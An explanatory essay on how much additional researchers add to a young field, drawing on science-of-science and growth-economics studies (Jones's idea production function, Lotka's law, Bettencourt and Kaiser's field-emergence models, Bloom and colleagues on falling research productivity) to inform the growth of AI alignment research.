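# How much additional researchers add to a young technical field, and what this implies for AI alignment research

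## What it means for one more researcher to add something

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is a young field, with hundreds of full-time researchers in 2025, and many of the people who fund it or work in it want it to grow quickly. How much they should spend on growth depends on how much the next researchers would add. Twice as many researchers might do twice as much useful work, more than that if they help one another, or much less if they repeat each other's experiments and wait for the same few supervisors. Economists, sociologists and historians of science have studied the same question in older fields, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

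### Average output and marginal return

A field's average output is its total output divided by its number of researchers. The marginal return is the change in the total when one more researcher joins. Suppose 50 researchers write 100 papers a year, and adding one more raises the total to 101. Average output barely changes, from 2 papers per researcher to 1.98, but the marginal return is only 1 paper. A funder deciding whether to pay for the fifty-first researcher needs to know the marginal return, but statistics on a field usually give only the average.

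The marginal return from adding a researcher is what the newcomer produces plus any change they cause in what others produce. A newcomer who writes one paper a year and also builds a tool that saves forty colleagues a week of work each adds far more than one paper. But if the newcomer writes one paper a year and takes up supervision time in which a senior colleague would have written two, total output falls until the training makes up for the loss.

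### A simple model

A common formula for diminishing returns is Y = R^λ, where Y is total output, R is the number of researchers, and λ (lambda) is the duplication exponent. If λ is 1, output grows in proportion to the number of researchers. If λ is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the output.

If λ = 0.75, doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by 2^0.75 = 1.68, so output per head falls to 0.84 times its earlier level. With ten times the researchers, output is 5.6 times as high and output per head is 0.56 times as high. To double its output, the field needs about 2.5 times as many people. The marginal return is the derivative of Y, which equals λ times average output, so the next researcher adds three quarters of what the average researcher produces, whatever the size of the field. In this model, each further researcher adds less than the one before, but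 total output keeps rising.

The exponent comes from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

where A is the level of technology, I is the research input (for example the number of researchers) and θ is a constant. The left side is the growth rate of technology. λ describes what happens when more people work at the same moment, and economists call a value below 1 the "stepping on toes" effect. β describes what happens as knowledge accumulates: if it is positive, each further percentage gain takes more work than the last. The short formula Y = R^λ leaves β out. That is harmless for a comparison of two field sizes at one moment, but a field that grows over thirty years becomes more crowded and also works through its easier problems, and a record of its output mixes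 the two effects.

Estimates of the exponent vary a great deal. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled the published estimates for research inputs, and Erdil and colleagues read the result as fairly strong diminishing returns. At the scale of single laboratories, *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) cites an analysis of 720 American bioscientists in which a 10% larger budget went with 7.5% more articles, an exponent of about 0.75. The paper's own data cover 12,720 researchers in Québec, where the exponents linking a researcher's grants to the number of articles ranged from 0.19 in the social sciences to 0.32 in natural science and engineering. With outliers removed, the range was 0.40 to 0.92. All these laboratory figures concern money that goes to one researcher, not people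 who join a field, and they depend so much on how outliers are treated that no single λ is very reliable.

### Logarithmic returns and the square-root rule

Under logarithmic returns, every doubling of resources adds the same amount. Growth from 100 researchers to 200 adds as much as growth from 200 to 400, although the second step takes twice as many additional people. The marginal return is therefore inversely proportional to the field's size, so one more person adds a tenth as much in a field ten times as large. With λ = 0.75, that person would still add 56% as much as in the smaller field.

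In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt derives this pattern from how problems vary in difficulty. A field might have ten problems that take about one year of work each, ten that take about ten years and ten that take about a hundred. If researchers solve the easiest first, the first ten solutions take 10 years of work, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. If solutions to hard problems are also worth no more on average than solutions to easy ones, each roughly tenfold increase in total effort produces the same benefit.

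The derivation assumes that the difficulties of problems are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude and that no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest. It does not require researchers to know which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt also modelled a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, in which researchers divide their effort equally among all the unsolved ones. The marginal return after 1,000 units of work was about a quarter of the return after 200 units, compared with a fifth under exact logarithmic returns. He expects the approximation to fail towards the beginning and end of a field's life, which limits its use for young fields. "Resources" in his argument means all the work a field has received so far, so the argument covers the using up of problems but not crowding at any one moment.

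In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed that half of all scientific papers come from "the top square root of the total number of scientific authors", as *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) words it. By this rule, 10 authors write half the papers in a field of 100, and 100 do in a field of 10,000. The rule only describes how concentrated output is in a field of a given size, so total output could still grow in proportion to the number of authors. But Price also argued that the number of good scientists grows more slowly than the number of scientists overall. If the leading group grows as the square root of the field, and only its work matters, then a field must quadruple in size to double its useful output, which is the formula Y = R^λ with λ = 0.5.

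In the table, a field starts with 100 researchers and an output of 100 units. In the logarithmic row, each doubling of researchers adds 68 units, a figure chosen to match the λ = 0.75 row at the first doubling.

| Researchers | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional growth (λ = 1) | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| λ = 0.75 | 100 | 168 | 283 | 476 |
| Square root (λ = 0.5) | 100 | 141 | 200 | 283 |
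| Logarithmic | 100 | 168 | 236 | 304 |

We can't distinguish λ = 0.75 from logarithmic returns by watching a field double in size once. Three doublings would be enough, but few fields grow eightfold while everything else about them stays the same.

In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a law of logarithmic returns for science. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tested it on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. The law held except in the early phases of both disciplines, where a square-root law seemed to fit better. Under a square-root law, each doubling of manpower adds more than the one before, so growth in those early phases adds more than Rescher's law would predict. However, the number of first-rate contributors gained from a given increase in manpower fluctuated strongly from period to period.

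Price's claim about good scientists found less support in American physics. Cole and Meyer (1985), in *Little science, big science revisited*, counted the new assistant professors whom PhD-granting physics departments appointed each year from 1963 to 1975, when the yearly intake rose sharply and then fell sharply. The share of each intake whose work drew at least one citation within three years stayed about the same. Cole and Meyer concluded that the number of scientists able to contribute grows in proportion to the number who enter. But one citation is a low bar, and the share of outstanding scientists could have fallen even though the share who cleared that bar did not.

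### How an average can fall when nobody gets worse

Average output can fall without diminishing returns if newcomers are less productive than the existing researchers. Suppose that 100 researchers produce 10 units each, and 100 newcomers who produce 4 units each join them. Total output rises 40%, from 1,000 to 1,400 units, while the average falls 30%, from 10 to 7. No individual has become less productive, and another 100 people like the newcomers would add another 400 units. An economist who saw only the totals and fitted Y = R^λ to them would calculate a λ of about 0.49, and might wrongly conclude that the researchers were making each other less productive.

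This is a composition effect, which is a change in an average that comes from who is in the group. Growth economists define research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the effective number of researchers, and by most of their estimates it has fallen for decades in the United States. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, attribute a substantial part of this fall to a decline in researchers' average ability as the research workforce grew. Its share of the labour force has tripled since the 1960s. They infer ability from earnings. Researchers who moved to other graduate jobs earned less than researchers who stayed, which suggests that people at the edge of the profession are less able than its average member. In their model, average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college. In a newer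 version with data to 2021, adjusting for ability halves the measured decline in research productivity.

The estimate depends on the assumption that pay follows research ability. Ekerdt and Wu also cite more direct evidence from Denmark, where the average IQ of new PhD students dropped substantially after the government expanded PhD enrolment in 2002. The effect of recruiting less able researchers stops growing once the research workforce stops growing faster than the rest of the labour force, but if average output is falling because the easy problems have run out, research will remain difficult even then.

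### What raises and lowers output per head

Three mechanisms can raise output per head as a field grows:

- Shared tools, such as software, datasets and instruments, save time for everyone who uses them, and a larger field has more users.
- Division of labour lets people spend their time on the part of the work that they do best.
- Learning from others lets researchers start from results, methods and failures that colleagues have already reported.

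Six can lower it:

- Duplication occurs when two people make the same discovery and the field gains it only once.
- Easy problems run out, because researchers tend to solve them first and leave the harder ones to later arrivals.
- Dilution is a fall in the field's average skill, knowledge or standards because newcomers have less of them than earlier members.
- Crowding out means that newcomers take posts, journal space or attention that existing researchers would have had.
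- Coordination costs are the hours that people spend on communicating, dividing the work and joining up the parts, and they grow with the number of people.
- Mentors, the experienced researchers who supervise newcomers and judge their work, become scarce when newcomers arrive faster than the field can produce people to train them.

Researchers have studied learning from others statistically more than any other mechanism that raises output. Neves and Sequeira (2018), in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, pooled the published estimates of how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce new knowledge. The average was a little below one, meaning that a 1% larger stock of knowledge raises the flow of new knowledge by slightly less than 1%. So adding researchers now can make later researchers more productive, even while today's researchers get in each other's way.

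Crowding out can leave the total unchanged or even reduce it. If a department has a fixed number of posts, a newcomer who wins one adds only the difference between their work and what the person who would otherwise have held the post would have done. Dilution alone does not hold down the total in this way. In the example of the 200 researchers, the average fell by 30%, but the original 100 produced as much as before.

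### Papers, citations and technical progress

A count of papers measures activity but not the size or value of each result, and researchers can split one finding into three papers or combine three findings in one. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) quotes an older description of the scientific paper as "an elastic yardstick of scientific achievement".

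Citations measure how much other authors use or notice a piece of work. They miss results that readers recognise late or use without citing, and they rise when a field grows because more people are writing papers that cite earlier work. To correct for this growth, Mongeon and colleagues divide each paper's citations by the average for its specialty and year. The corrected figure is good for comparing researchers with their contemporaries. But its average across a specialty is always one, so it cannot be used to tell whether the specialty is producing better or worse work than before.

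Technical progress, where a field has an agreed measure of it, is closer to what people want from research. Erdil and colleagues track how the computation that the chess program Stockfish needed to reach the same standard of play fell from 2013 to 2024. The series jumps in 2020, when Stockfish's developers brought in neural networks, a technique from outside computer chess. A performance measure therefore includes gains from ideas developed outside the field, and it misses any gain in understanding that has not yet improved performance.

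The number of researchers is hard to measure too. For Stockfish, the relevant group could be the people who work on leading chess engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a new field the narrow count often grows much faster, since it starts from a lower base. If output doubles while the narrow count rises tenfold and the broad count doubles, the narrow count implies a λ of 0.3 and the broad count a λ of 1. Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure of research input fits the data significantly better than assuming that λ is zero, which would mean the number of researchers made no difference. They treat this as a weakness of the data, but it is also a reason to study cases where the number of researchers changed suddenly and for a known cause.

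### How unequally researchers produce

The chemist and statistician Alfred Lotka counted the authors in the index of *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907 to 1916 and published the result in 1926. The number of authors with n papers was about 1/n² of the number with one paper. Under this rule, now known as Lotka's law, about 60% of authors have one paper, 15% have two, 7% have three, and only about 6% have more than ten. The typical author has written one paper, but if the most prolific has written 100, the average is just over three.

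Lotka's evidence was rough. He credited only the senior author of a joint paper, and he found his exponent by fitting a straight line to a graph with logarithmic axes. Statisticians have since found this method unreliable, as *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (2016) recounts. The exponent also differs between fields. For publications on artificial intelligence, *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) finds an exponent of 2.84 instead of 2, which means that about 81% of authors have one paper and 11% have two. Part of the inequality arises because someone who entered the field in the last year of the counting period has had little time to publish.

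Bertolotti and colleagues estimated productivity from a survey instead of counting papers. The survey asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research money or fewer administrative duties, and the economists inferred from the answers how productive the professors believed themselves to be. Within a major field, a researcher at the 90th percentile was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. Within narrower fields, and after accounting for other differences, the ratio was about 29. These figures come from hypothetical choices, and the economists treat them as plausible upper bounds. The figures also don't separate lasting ability from advantages built up over a career, such as a good laboratory or a reputation.

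When contributions are anywhere near this unequal, the expected contribution of one more researcher is an average that most newcomers will fall below and a few will exceed many times over. If a field takes in only twenty or thirty people, whether the expansion appears to have worked can depend on whether one of them is exceptional.

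## Young fields followed from their first papers

The physicist Luís Bettencourt, the historian of science David Kaiser and several colleagues have followed new research fields from their first papers to see how each field recruited people and how its output changed. In *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (2008), they studied six fields: cosmological inflation (a very rapid expansion of the early universe), cosmic strings (hypothetical defects left over from the same period), prions (misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease), H5N1 bird flu, carbon nanotubes and quantum computing. They searched large publication databases by keyword and citation, then counted each year's papers and authors.

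### Recruitment as contagion

Their model borrows from epidemiology. A research topic passes from person to person like an infection, and everyone who might work on it belongs to one of four groups:

- Susceptible people (S) could take up the topic but have not yet done so.
- Exposed people (E) are learning it but have not published on it.
- Active researchers (I, for "infected") publish on it and can pass it on.
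- Recovered people (R) have stopped publishing on it.

Apart from a term for repeated contacts, which mattered mainly for prions, the equations are

dS/dt = ΛN − βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − κE

dI/dt = κE − γI

dR/dt = γI

where N is the sum of the four groups. Λ is the rate at which new susceptible people arrive, for example as students. β measures how readily contact with active researchers draws people in, κ is the rate at which exposed people finish their training, and γ is the rate at which active researchers leave. A field with few active researchers grows slowly at first, because there is hardly anyone to learn from. It then speeds up, and it levels off when it runs out of susceptible people, unless new ones keep arriving.

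The model includes an exposed group because students need time to become practitioners. The fitted training time, 1/κ, ranged from 1.4 years for bird flu to 5 years for inflation, so new recruits add to a field's papers only after a delay of that length. How long people stayed active varied more, from about seven months for cosmic strings to ten years for carbon nanotubes. In the model, an active researcher can train any number of newcomers without producing less, so it cannot show a shortage of mentors.

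The model fits the growth in author numbers closely in all six fields, but this is weak evidence that contagion drove the growth. The researchers could adjust nine numbers for each field, and a running total of authors is a smooth curve that many models would fit. For quantum computing, they let the pool of susceptible people start growing only in 1990 because that matched the data. They also acknowledge that they would need better data to tell whether a field grew because new people arrived or because it converted people already nearby.

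### Papers and new authors

The same team found a simpler pattern in the output. In each field, the number of papers published in a year followed a power of the number of authors who first appeared in that year:

new papers = C × (new authors)^α

C is a constant. If α is 1, papers rise in proportion to new authors. If α is above 1, papers per new author rise as the yearly intake grows, and if it is below 1, they fall. The last column of the table gives the implied change in papers per new author when the intake doubles.

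| Field | Exponent α | Papers per new author when intake doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing (after 1994–95) | 1.37 | +29% |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.32 | +25% |
| Cosmological inflation | 1.28 | +21% |
| Cosmic strings | 1.13 | +9% |
| H5N1 influenza | 0.87 | −9% |
| Prions and scrapie | 0.78 | −14% |

Bettencourt and colleagues read an exponent above 1 as a sign of rising individual productivity and new opportunities, and one below 1 as typical of a "dying subject matter". If the first reading is right, young fields can have increasing returns, with each researcher producing more as others join. But the exponent relates papers to newcomers rather than to everyone working in the field, so it is not the λ of the simple model. Suppose 100 people enter a field every year and each writes one paper a year for ten years. The field produces 100 papers in its first year and 1,000 in its tenth,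 so papers per new author rise tenfold even though nobody has become more productive. Cosmological inflation grew in roughly this way, adding a steady number of authors each year for more than twenty years, so its exponent of 1.28 is poor evidence of increasing returns.

Accelerating recruitment causes the opposite distortion. Papers per newcomer can fall even if everyone's output is constant, because newcomers make up a growing share of active researchers. This explanation would fit bird flu research, which was expanding fast and showed no sign of saturation, a pattern that is hard to reconcile with a dying subject.

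Quantum computing is the most informative of the six because its exponent changed, from 1.00 until about 1994–95 to 1.37 afterwards. In the mid-1990s, Peter Shor and Lov Grover published algorithms that showed what a quantum computer could do better than an ordinary one, and experimenters built the first small demonstrations. Those results gave people a reason to join and more to write about. The rise in papers per newcomer may therefore have little to do with the number of researchers. Bettencourt and colleagues suggest that heavy funding and media attention may also have raised the exponents in the two technological fields.

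Dong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields*, avoid the problem with newcomers by counting all distinct authors. They compared the total papers and authors that hundreds of subfields of physics, mathematics and economics had accumulated over about four decades. The number of papers scaled as the number of authors raised to the power 1.04 in physics, 1.07 in mathematics and 1.01 in economics. A mathematical subfield with ten times as many authors as another would have about 19% more papers per author, and an economic one about 2% more. These results give no sign that people in large subfields publish less, but a small subfield would not necessarily follow the same pattern as it grew.

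### Longer author lists

Paper counts become harder to interpret when researchers work in larger teams. Suppose four researchers each write one paper a year alone, then start working in pairs and still produce four papers a year in total. Each researcher's list now grows by two papers a year instead of one. In general, if N researchers produce P papers with an average of k authors each, the average researcher's list contains P × k / N papers, so it lengthens when k rises even if P and N stay fixed.

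This does not inflate the exponents above, because each paper counts once, however many authors it has. Larger teams could even lower the exponents, since each paper then adds more new authors. Peridynamics, a young theory of how materials deform and crack, may be an example. *The Evolution of the Peridynamics Community in Its First Quarter Century* (2026) reports that the number of authors has tripled since 2019, while publications have somewhat more than doubled. The number of teams with five or more authors also more than doubled, so longer author lists could explain at least part of the fall in papers per author.

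Dong and colleagues repeated their analysis with author listings as the input, so a paper with five authors counts five times. Every exponent then dropped below 1, to 0.88 for physics, 0.96 for mathematics and 0.95 for economics. This happened because larger subfields have more authors per paper, and in physics the effect comes largely from huge experimental collaborations. Whether the same data show increasing or diminishing returns therefore depends on how authors are counted.

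The usual remedy is fractional counting, which divides one unit of credit for each paper among its authors, most simply in equal parts. Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers' Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, applied a version of it to 41,427 researchers who began publishing between 1900 and 1998. They divided the number of papers each person published in their first fifteen years by the average number of co-authors. Paper counts had risen in recent decades, but the adjusted figure had not risen over the century.

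Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, studied more recent researchers in five broad fields at Western institutions. The main analysis covers 90,735 people who started publishing between 1996 and 2015 and follows each for ten years. To avoid mixing up people with similar names, Leibel kept only researchers whose publication records matched in two independent databases. He gave the first author of each paper the most credit and the last author the second most, so that on a three-author paper the first receives 61%, the last 28% and the middle one 11%. The table compares researchers who started in 1996–1999 with those who started in 2011–2014.

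| Field | Papers per researcher | Authors per paper | Fractional output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and materials | +46% | +62% | +8% |
| Engineering | +44% | +47% | −3% |
| Health sciences | +40% | +56% | +1% |
| Earth and environment | +39% | +46% | −4% |
| Life sciences | +22% | +39% | −9% |

Leibel then reran the analysis in sixteen ways for each field, varying the database, the credit rule and the definition of an active researcher. The small rise in chemistry disappeared, but the fall in the life sciences remained.

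The sample leaves out people who stopped publishing within ten years, and the kind of researcher who lasts that long may have changed. But when Leibel included everyone who lasted at least five years, the evidence for a decline was stronger. A harder problem is that papers don't all represent the same amount of work. Leibel cites a comparison that found life-science articles from 2013 had more figures and much more supplementary material than those from the early 1990s. If each paper now contains more, stable fractional output could hide a rise in what researchers produce or, equally, in the work it takes to get anything published.

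The number of scientific publications has meanwhile grown by about 4% a year over the history of modern science, according to *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020). If output per researcher has been flat, most of that growth must have come from additional researchers. So λ is probably close to 1 when output is measured in papers. But I would expect this even in a field that had stopped making progress, because researchers need papers for their careers and tend to publish at the customary rate.

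### When separate groups join up

Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, looked at co-authorship for a different sign that a field was maturing. They added string theory and cold fusion to the six earlier fields and drew a network for each, in which every author is a point and a line joins any two who have published together. A new field starts as scattered clusters, each typically a single research group. As it grows, some authors publish with people in other clusters, until most of the field belongs to one connected network, called a giant component.

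*The dynamics of scientific discovery* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2008), a report on the same eight fields, describes how this happens. The number of links grows as a power of the number of authors, with an exponent that ranged from 1.05 for bird flu to 1.38 for inflation and is unrelated to the exponent for papers. With an exponent of 1.2, doubling the authors raises the number of links per author by 15%, and once the average author has enough links, the clusters merge. This doesn't happen at any particular size. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015), a later study of nine fields, puts the merger at 61 authors for prions, 171 for quantum computing and 6,285 for sustainability science.

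Cold fusion was the exception. In 1989 electrochemists in Utah reported nuclear fusion at room temperature, and researchers from several disciplines rushed to investigate. Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, counted 246 publications in 1989 and 320 in 1990, but only 96 in 1992 and 20 in 2001, after the scientific community had rejected the original claim. The field had 1,637 authors in Bettencourt and Kaiser's data, many more than inflation or cosmic strings had when their networks merged, but its links per author never increased and no giant component formed. Bettencourt and Kaiser attribute this to the lack of a solid experimental or conceptual result that separate groups could build on.

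Their account of quantum computing is similar. Before 1994–95 the field grew slightly without becoming more connected, because it had no common framework. If shared methods have to come first, encouraging groups to coauthor papers will not by itself turn a collection of projects into a field. Bettencourt and Kaiser are more hopeful about policy, and suggest that more contact between scientists could speed up discovery. They point to postdoctoral researchers, who carry methods and working relationships with them when they change institutions. But their data show only that connection and success are correlated, and cold fusion is a single failed case.

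Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, tested the pattern on many more topics. They used a computer program to sort 189,000 condensed matter physics preprints into 50 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts. In 22 topics, researchers formed a dense giant component. In another 17 they formed only a loose, branching one, and in 9 there was little or no sign of one. Some of these failures came from missing data, because ten experimental topics formed large components when Citron and Way used a database that covered them better.

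The result also depends on treating every collaboration as permanent. When Citron and Way deleted links that authors had not renewed within two or five years, many giant components formed much more slowly or not at all, although the one in quantum computing remained under the five-year limit. An established field can also lack a giant component because its groups rarely work together. *Scale-free identity* (2024) reports none in economic sociology or social network analysis, and interprets this as decentralised collaboration. In other fields, a giant component can take decades to form. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) finds that the largest component in transportation research held 3.4% of authors in 1975 and 67.4% by 2025.

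A connected network also doesn't mean that a field's ideas are right. Cosmic strings and inflation were rival explanations of how structure formed in the universe. Both fields developed giant components and had paper exponents above 1. Precise measurements of the radiation left over from the Big Bang then favoured inflation, and fewer new authors took up cosmic strings. The work on cosmic strings may still have been worthwhile, since testing a rival theory helped physicists come to prefer inflation, but neither the papers nor the network could have shown which theory would win. They also don't indicate whether a new idea gets noticed once a field has become very large.

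## Chips, crops and medicines: more researchers for the same rate of progress

Some industries have a technical measure of progress going back decades, so economists can compare what researchers achieved with how much research it took. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) does this for computer chips, farm crops, medicine and the American economy as a whole. In almost every case, research effort rose several-fold while the rate of progress stayed level or fell. A working paper with the same title (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) gives the measurements in detail.

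### Counting researchers by what they cost

Companies rarely publish how many people work on a particular technology, but many publish what they spend on research. Bloom and colleagues therefore calculate an "effective number of researchers" by dividing research spending by the average earnings of American men with at least four years of college. If a company spends $10 million when average earnings are $50,000, it has 200 effective researchers. If its spending later rises six-fold to $60 million while average earnings double to $100,000, it has 600, so its research effort has only tripled.

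Wages rise as an economy grows, so the same team costs more each decade. If effort were measured in dollars, it would appear to rise, and productivity to fall, even if the team kept up the same rate of progress. Dividing spending by the wage corrects for this. It also gives less weight to less able researchers, if they earn less. However, research spending includes equipment and materials, so an 18-fold rise in effective researchers doesn't mean that 18 times as many people work in the laboratories.

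### Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That is continuous growth of about 35% a year, a rate Bloom and colleagues treat as constant from 1971 to 2014. Over the same period, the effective number of researchers at the main chip companies and their equipment suppliers rose 18-fold.

If research productivity had stayed constant, 18 times the researchers would have made chip density grow 18 times as fast. Density grew no faster, so research productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. At that rate, productivity halves about every ten years, and the industry has to double its research effort each decade to keep density growing at the same rate.

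The size of the fall depends on which spending is counted. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each company's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, they found an 8-fold fall. A broader count gave a 26-fold fall. For Intel alone the fall was 347-fold, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one company. Ideas borrowed from other fields probably don't explain the fall, because they would make chip research look more productive. Missing records of early research would be a more serious problem, because they would exaggerate the rise in effort.

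The result also depends on measuring progress in percentages. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies density by about three million, so an effective researcher in 2014 added about 160,000 times as many transistors per chip as one in 1971. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises technology by a fixed percentage, because growth models usually define it that way. They concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

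### Crops, medicines and the whole economy

The table gives some of their results. The crop rows count only research on improving seeds, and the disease rows count only publications about clinical trials.

| Field | Measure of progress | Period | Research effort | Research productivity per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | ×18 | −6.8% |
| Corn | Yield per acre | 1969–2009 | ×23 | −9.9% |
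| Wheat | Yield per acre | 1969–2009 | ×6 | −6.1% |
| New drugs | Approvals | 1970–2014 | ×9 | −3.5% |
| Cancer | Years of life saved | 1975–2006 | ×14 | −5.1% |
| Heart disease | Years of life saved | 1968–2011 | ×24 | −7.2% |
| US economy | Total factor productivity | 1930s–2000s | ×23 | −5.1% |

The choice between percentages and absolute gains matters much less for crops than for chips. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, so measuring absolute gains instead of percentages would change the result by a factor of about two at most. Research effort on corn rose far more than twofold. Across the four crops, research productivity fell by about 6% a year for seed research, and by about 4% a year when Bloom and colleagues included work on pesticides and other crop protection. But on this wider definition, research productivity for cotton rose by 1.3%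 a year.

For medicine, Bloom and colleagues count absolute gains, because life expectancy has tended to rise by a steady number of years per decade. The number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year shows little trend, although drug companies do far more research than in 1970. Research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007, but by 2014 the decline had narrowed to 5-fold. These counts weight minor and major drugs equally.

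The disease figures are weaker evidence because research spending is hard to divide by disease, so Bloom and colleagues use the number of publications to measure effort. Each publication of a cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and to just over one in 2006. Research productivity fell by 5.1% a year if they count only publications of trials, but by only 0.6% if they count every publication on cancer. Researchers can also publish more papers without doing more research, which would look like a fall in productivity.

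Research productivity has fallen across the whole economy, even though new technologies can sustain progress when older ones run into difficulties, as electric power did after steam. Total factor productivity is the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, and its growth includes gains from entirely new products. Research productivity on this measure fell 41-fold after the 1930s, because research effort rose 23-fold while growth slowed by a factor of less than two.

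### Harder ideas or more duplication?

The growth equation introduced earlier, (1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ, splits research productivity into parts. Dividing both sides by the number of researchers, I, gives

research productivity = θ × A^(−β) × I^(λ−1)

The term A^(−β) captures ideas getting harder to find, and I^(λ−1) captures duplication and crowding. In annual rates, the equation becomes

fall in research productivity = β × (growth of A) + (1 − λ) × (growth of I)

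For chips, research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, while technology grew by 35% and research effort by 6.8%. Putting these numbers into the equation gives 35β = 6.8λ. The data therefore fit both λ = 1 with β = 0.19 and λ = 0.5 with β = 0.10. Harder ideas explain the whole decline in the first case and half of it in the second.

We can't tell from the data which of these answers is right, because technology and research effort both rose smoothly for four decades. A sudden change in the number of researchers would be more informative. If the industry had doubled its research effort overnight, growth in chip density would have jumped from 35% to 70% a year with λ = 1, but to just under 50% with λ = 0.5. If it had instead held its effort constant, growth would have slowed over ten years to about 21% with λ = 1 and 26% with λ = 0.5.

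Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 for their main results. They argue that dividing by wages already allows for less able recruits, and that a lower λ would change the size of the decline but not its direction. With λ = 0.75, harder ideas would still reduce the productivity of chip research by 5.1% a year. They also expect duplication to matter less when a field expands gradually than when it tries to double in a single year.

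Bloom and colleagues found no consensus on the right value of λ. The laboratory estimates given earlier ran from 0.19 to 0.92, but they note that the economist Michael Kremer considered values above 1, which would mean that researchers gain more from each other's presence than they lose. They also cite work by Joseph Zeira in which researchers duplicate each other's efforts even though λ equals 1, so an estimate of λ does not directly measure duplication.

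Values of β for whole economies vary just as widely. Ekerdt and Wu list estimates from studies of long-run growth that range from 2.6 to 20 in the notation used here. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy imply a β of about 3.1. But Michael Peters obtained a β of only 0.12 using data on Germany's post-war population expulsions. His evidence comes from a sudden movement of people rather than a slow trend, although it concerns the growth of local economies, not research teams.

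Comparing β across fields shows that research productivity fell unusually little for each doubling of chip density. With λ = 1, it fell by about 13% per doubling, compared with nearly 90% for each doubling of total factor productivity in the whole economy. Productivity in chip research fell quickly over time because the technology advanced so quickly, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that the huge expansion of chip research may itself have caused much of the decline.

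### The burden of knowledge

In a 2009 paper on the "burden of knowledge", Benjamin Jones offers one explanation of why β might be positive. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have more to learn before they can add to it. They can either train for longer or specialise more narrowly. Longer training leaves fewer years for research, so three extra years would take 7.5% of a 40-year research career. With narrower specialisation, a problem that one person could once have solved needs a team.

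Bloom and colleagues report Jones's findings that inventors had become older when they received their first patent and that research teams had grown. Both findings fit his explanation, though teams can also grow for other reasons, such as larger instruments or changes in who gets credited as an author.

On this account, each researcher may be as able as their predecessors and still contribute less. Better textbooks, or a theory that replaces many separate facts, could shorten researchers' training, but hiring more people doesn't.

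### Did the average researcher become less able?

In the strongest reply to Bloom and colleagues, Ekerdt and Wu argue that much of the decline in research productivity occurred because researchers' average ability fell as more people entered research. If they are right, ideas became harder to find by much less than the totals suggest. Their estimate comes from a model of who becomes a researcher.

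Each person in the model has a general ability that is useful in any graduate job, one specific to research and one specific to other graduate work. People first decide whether a degree is worth its cost. Graduates then choose between research and other work based on the pay they could expect and how much they like each job. The mix of abilities in the population stays fixed, so the average ability of researchers changes only when different people become researchers.

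After 1960, the share of workers with a degree rose from about 10% to 37%, which brought people with lower general ability into the pool that researchers come from. Over the same period, the share of graduates who chose research fell from 5.6% to about 3.7%, which made selection within the pool slightly stricter and raised researchers' average ability a little. The expansion of college had a much larger effect, so overall their average ability fell by an estimated 49%.

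*Student Abilities During the Expansion of U.S. Education, 1950-2000* (Hendricks and Schoellman, 2009) describes the same mechanism for education generally. If more able students stay in school longer, expanding education lowers the average ability at each level of schooling. Someone who moves from the top of the non-graduates to the bottom of the graduates can lower the average ability of both groups.

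Ekerdt and Wu infer the strength of this selection from pay. Researchers who left the profession were among its lower earners, but graduates who moved into research had earned more than their former colleagues. In the model, this means that people on the boundary between research and other work are more able than the typical graduate outside research but less able than the typical researcher. Earnings also became more spread out among graduates, as the model predicts if colleges admitted people with a wider range of abilities.

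Ekerdt and Wu make the strong assumption that the entire increase in the spread of graduates' earnings came from changes in who went to college. If technology or pay practices also widened the gap between high and low earners of given abilities, the estimated fall in ability is too large. An independent study by Pedro Carneiro and Sokbae Lee gives their estimate some support. It found that the pay advantage of a degree would have been about 30% larger if graduates' ability had not declined, compared with about 32% in Ekerdt and Wu's model.

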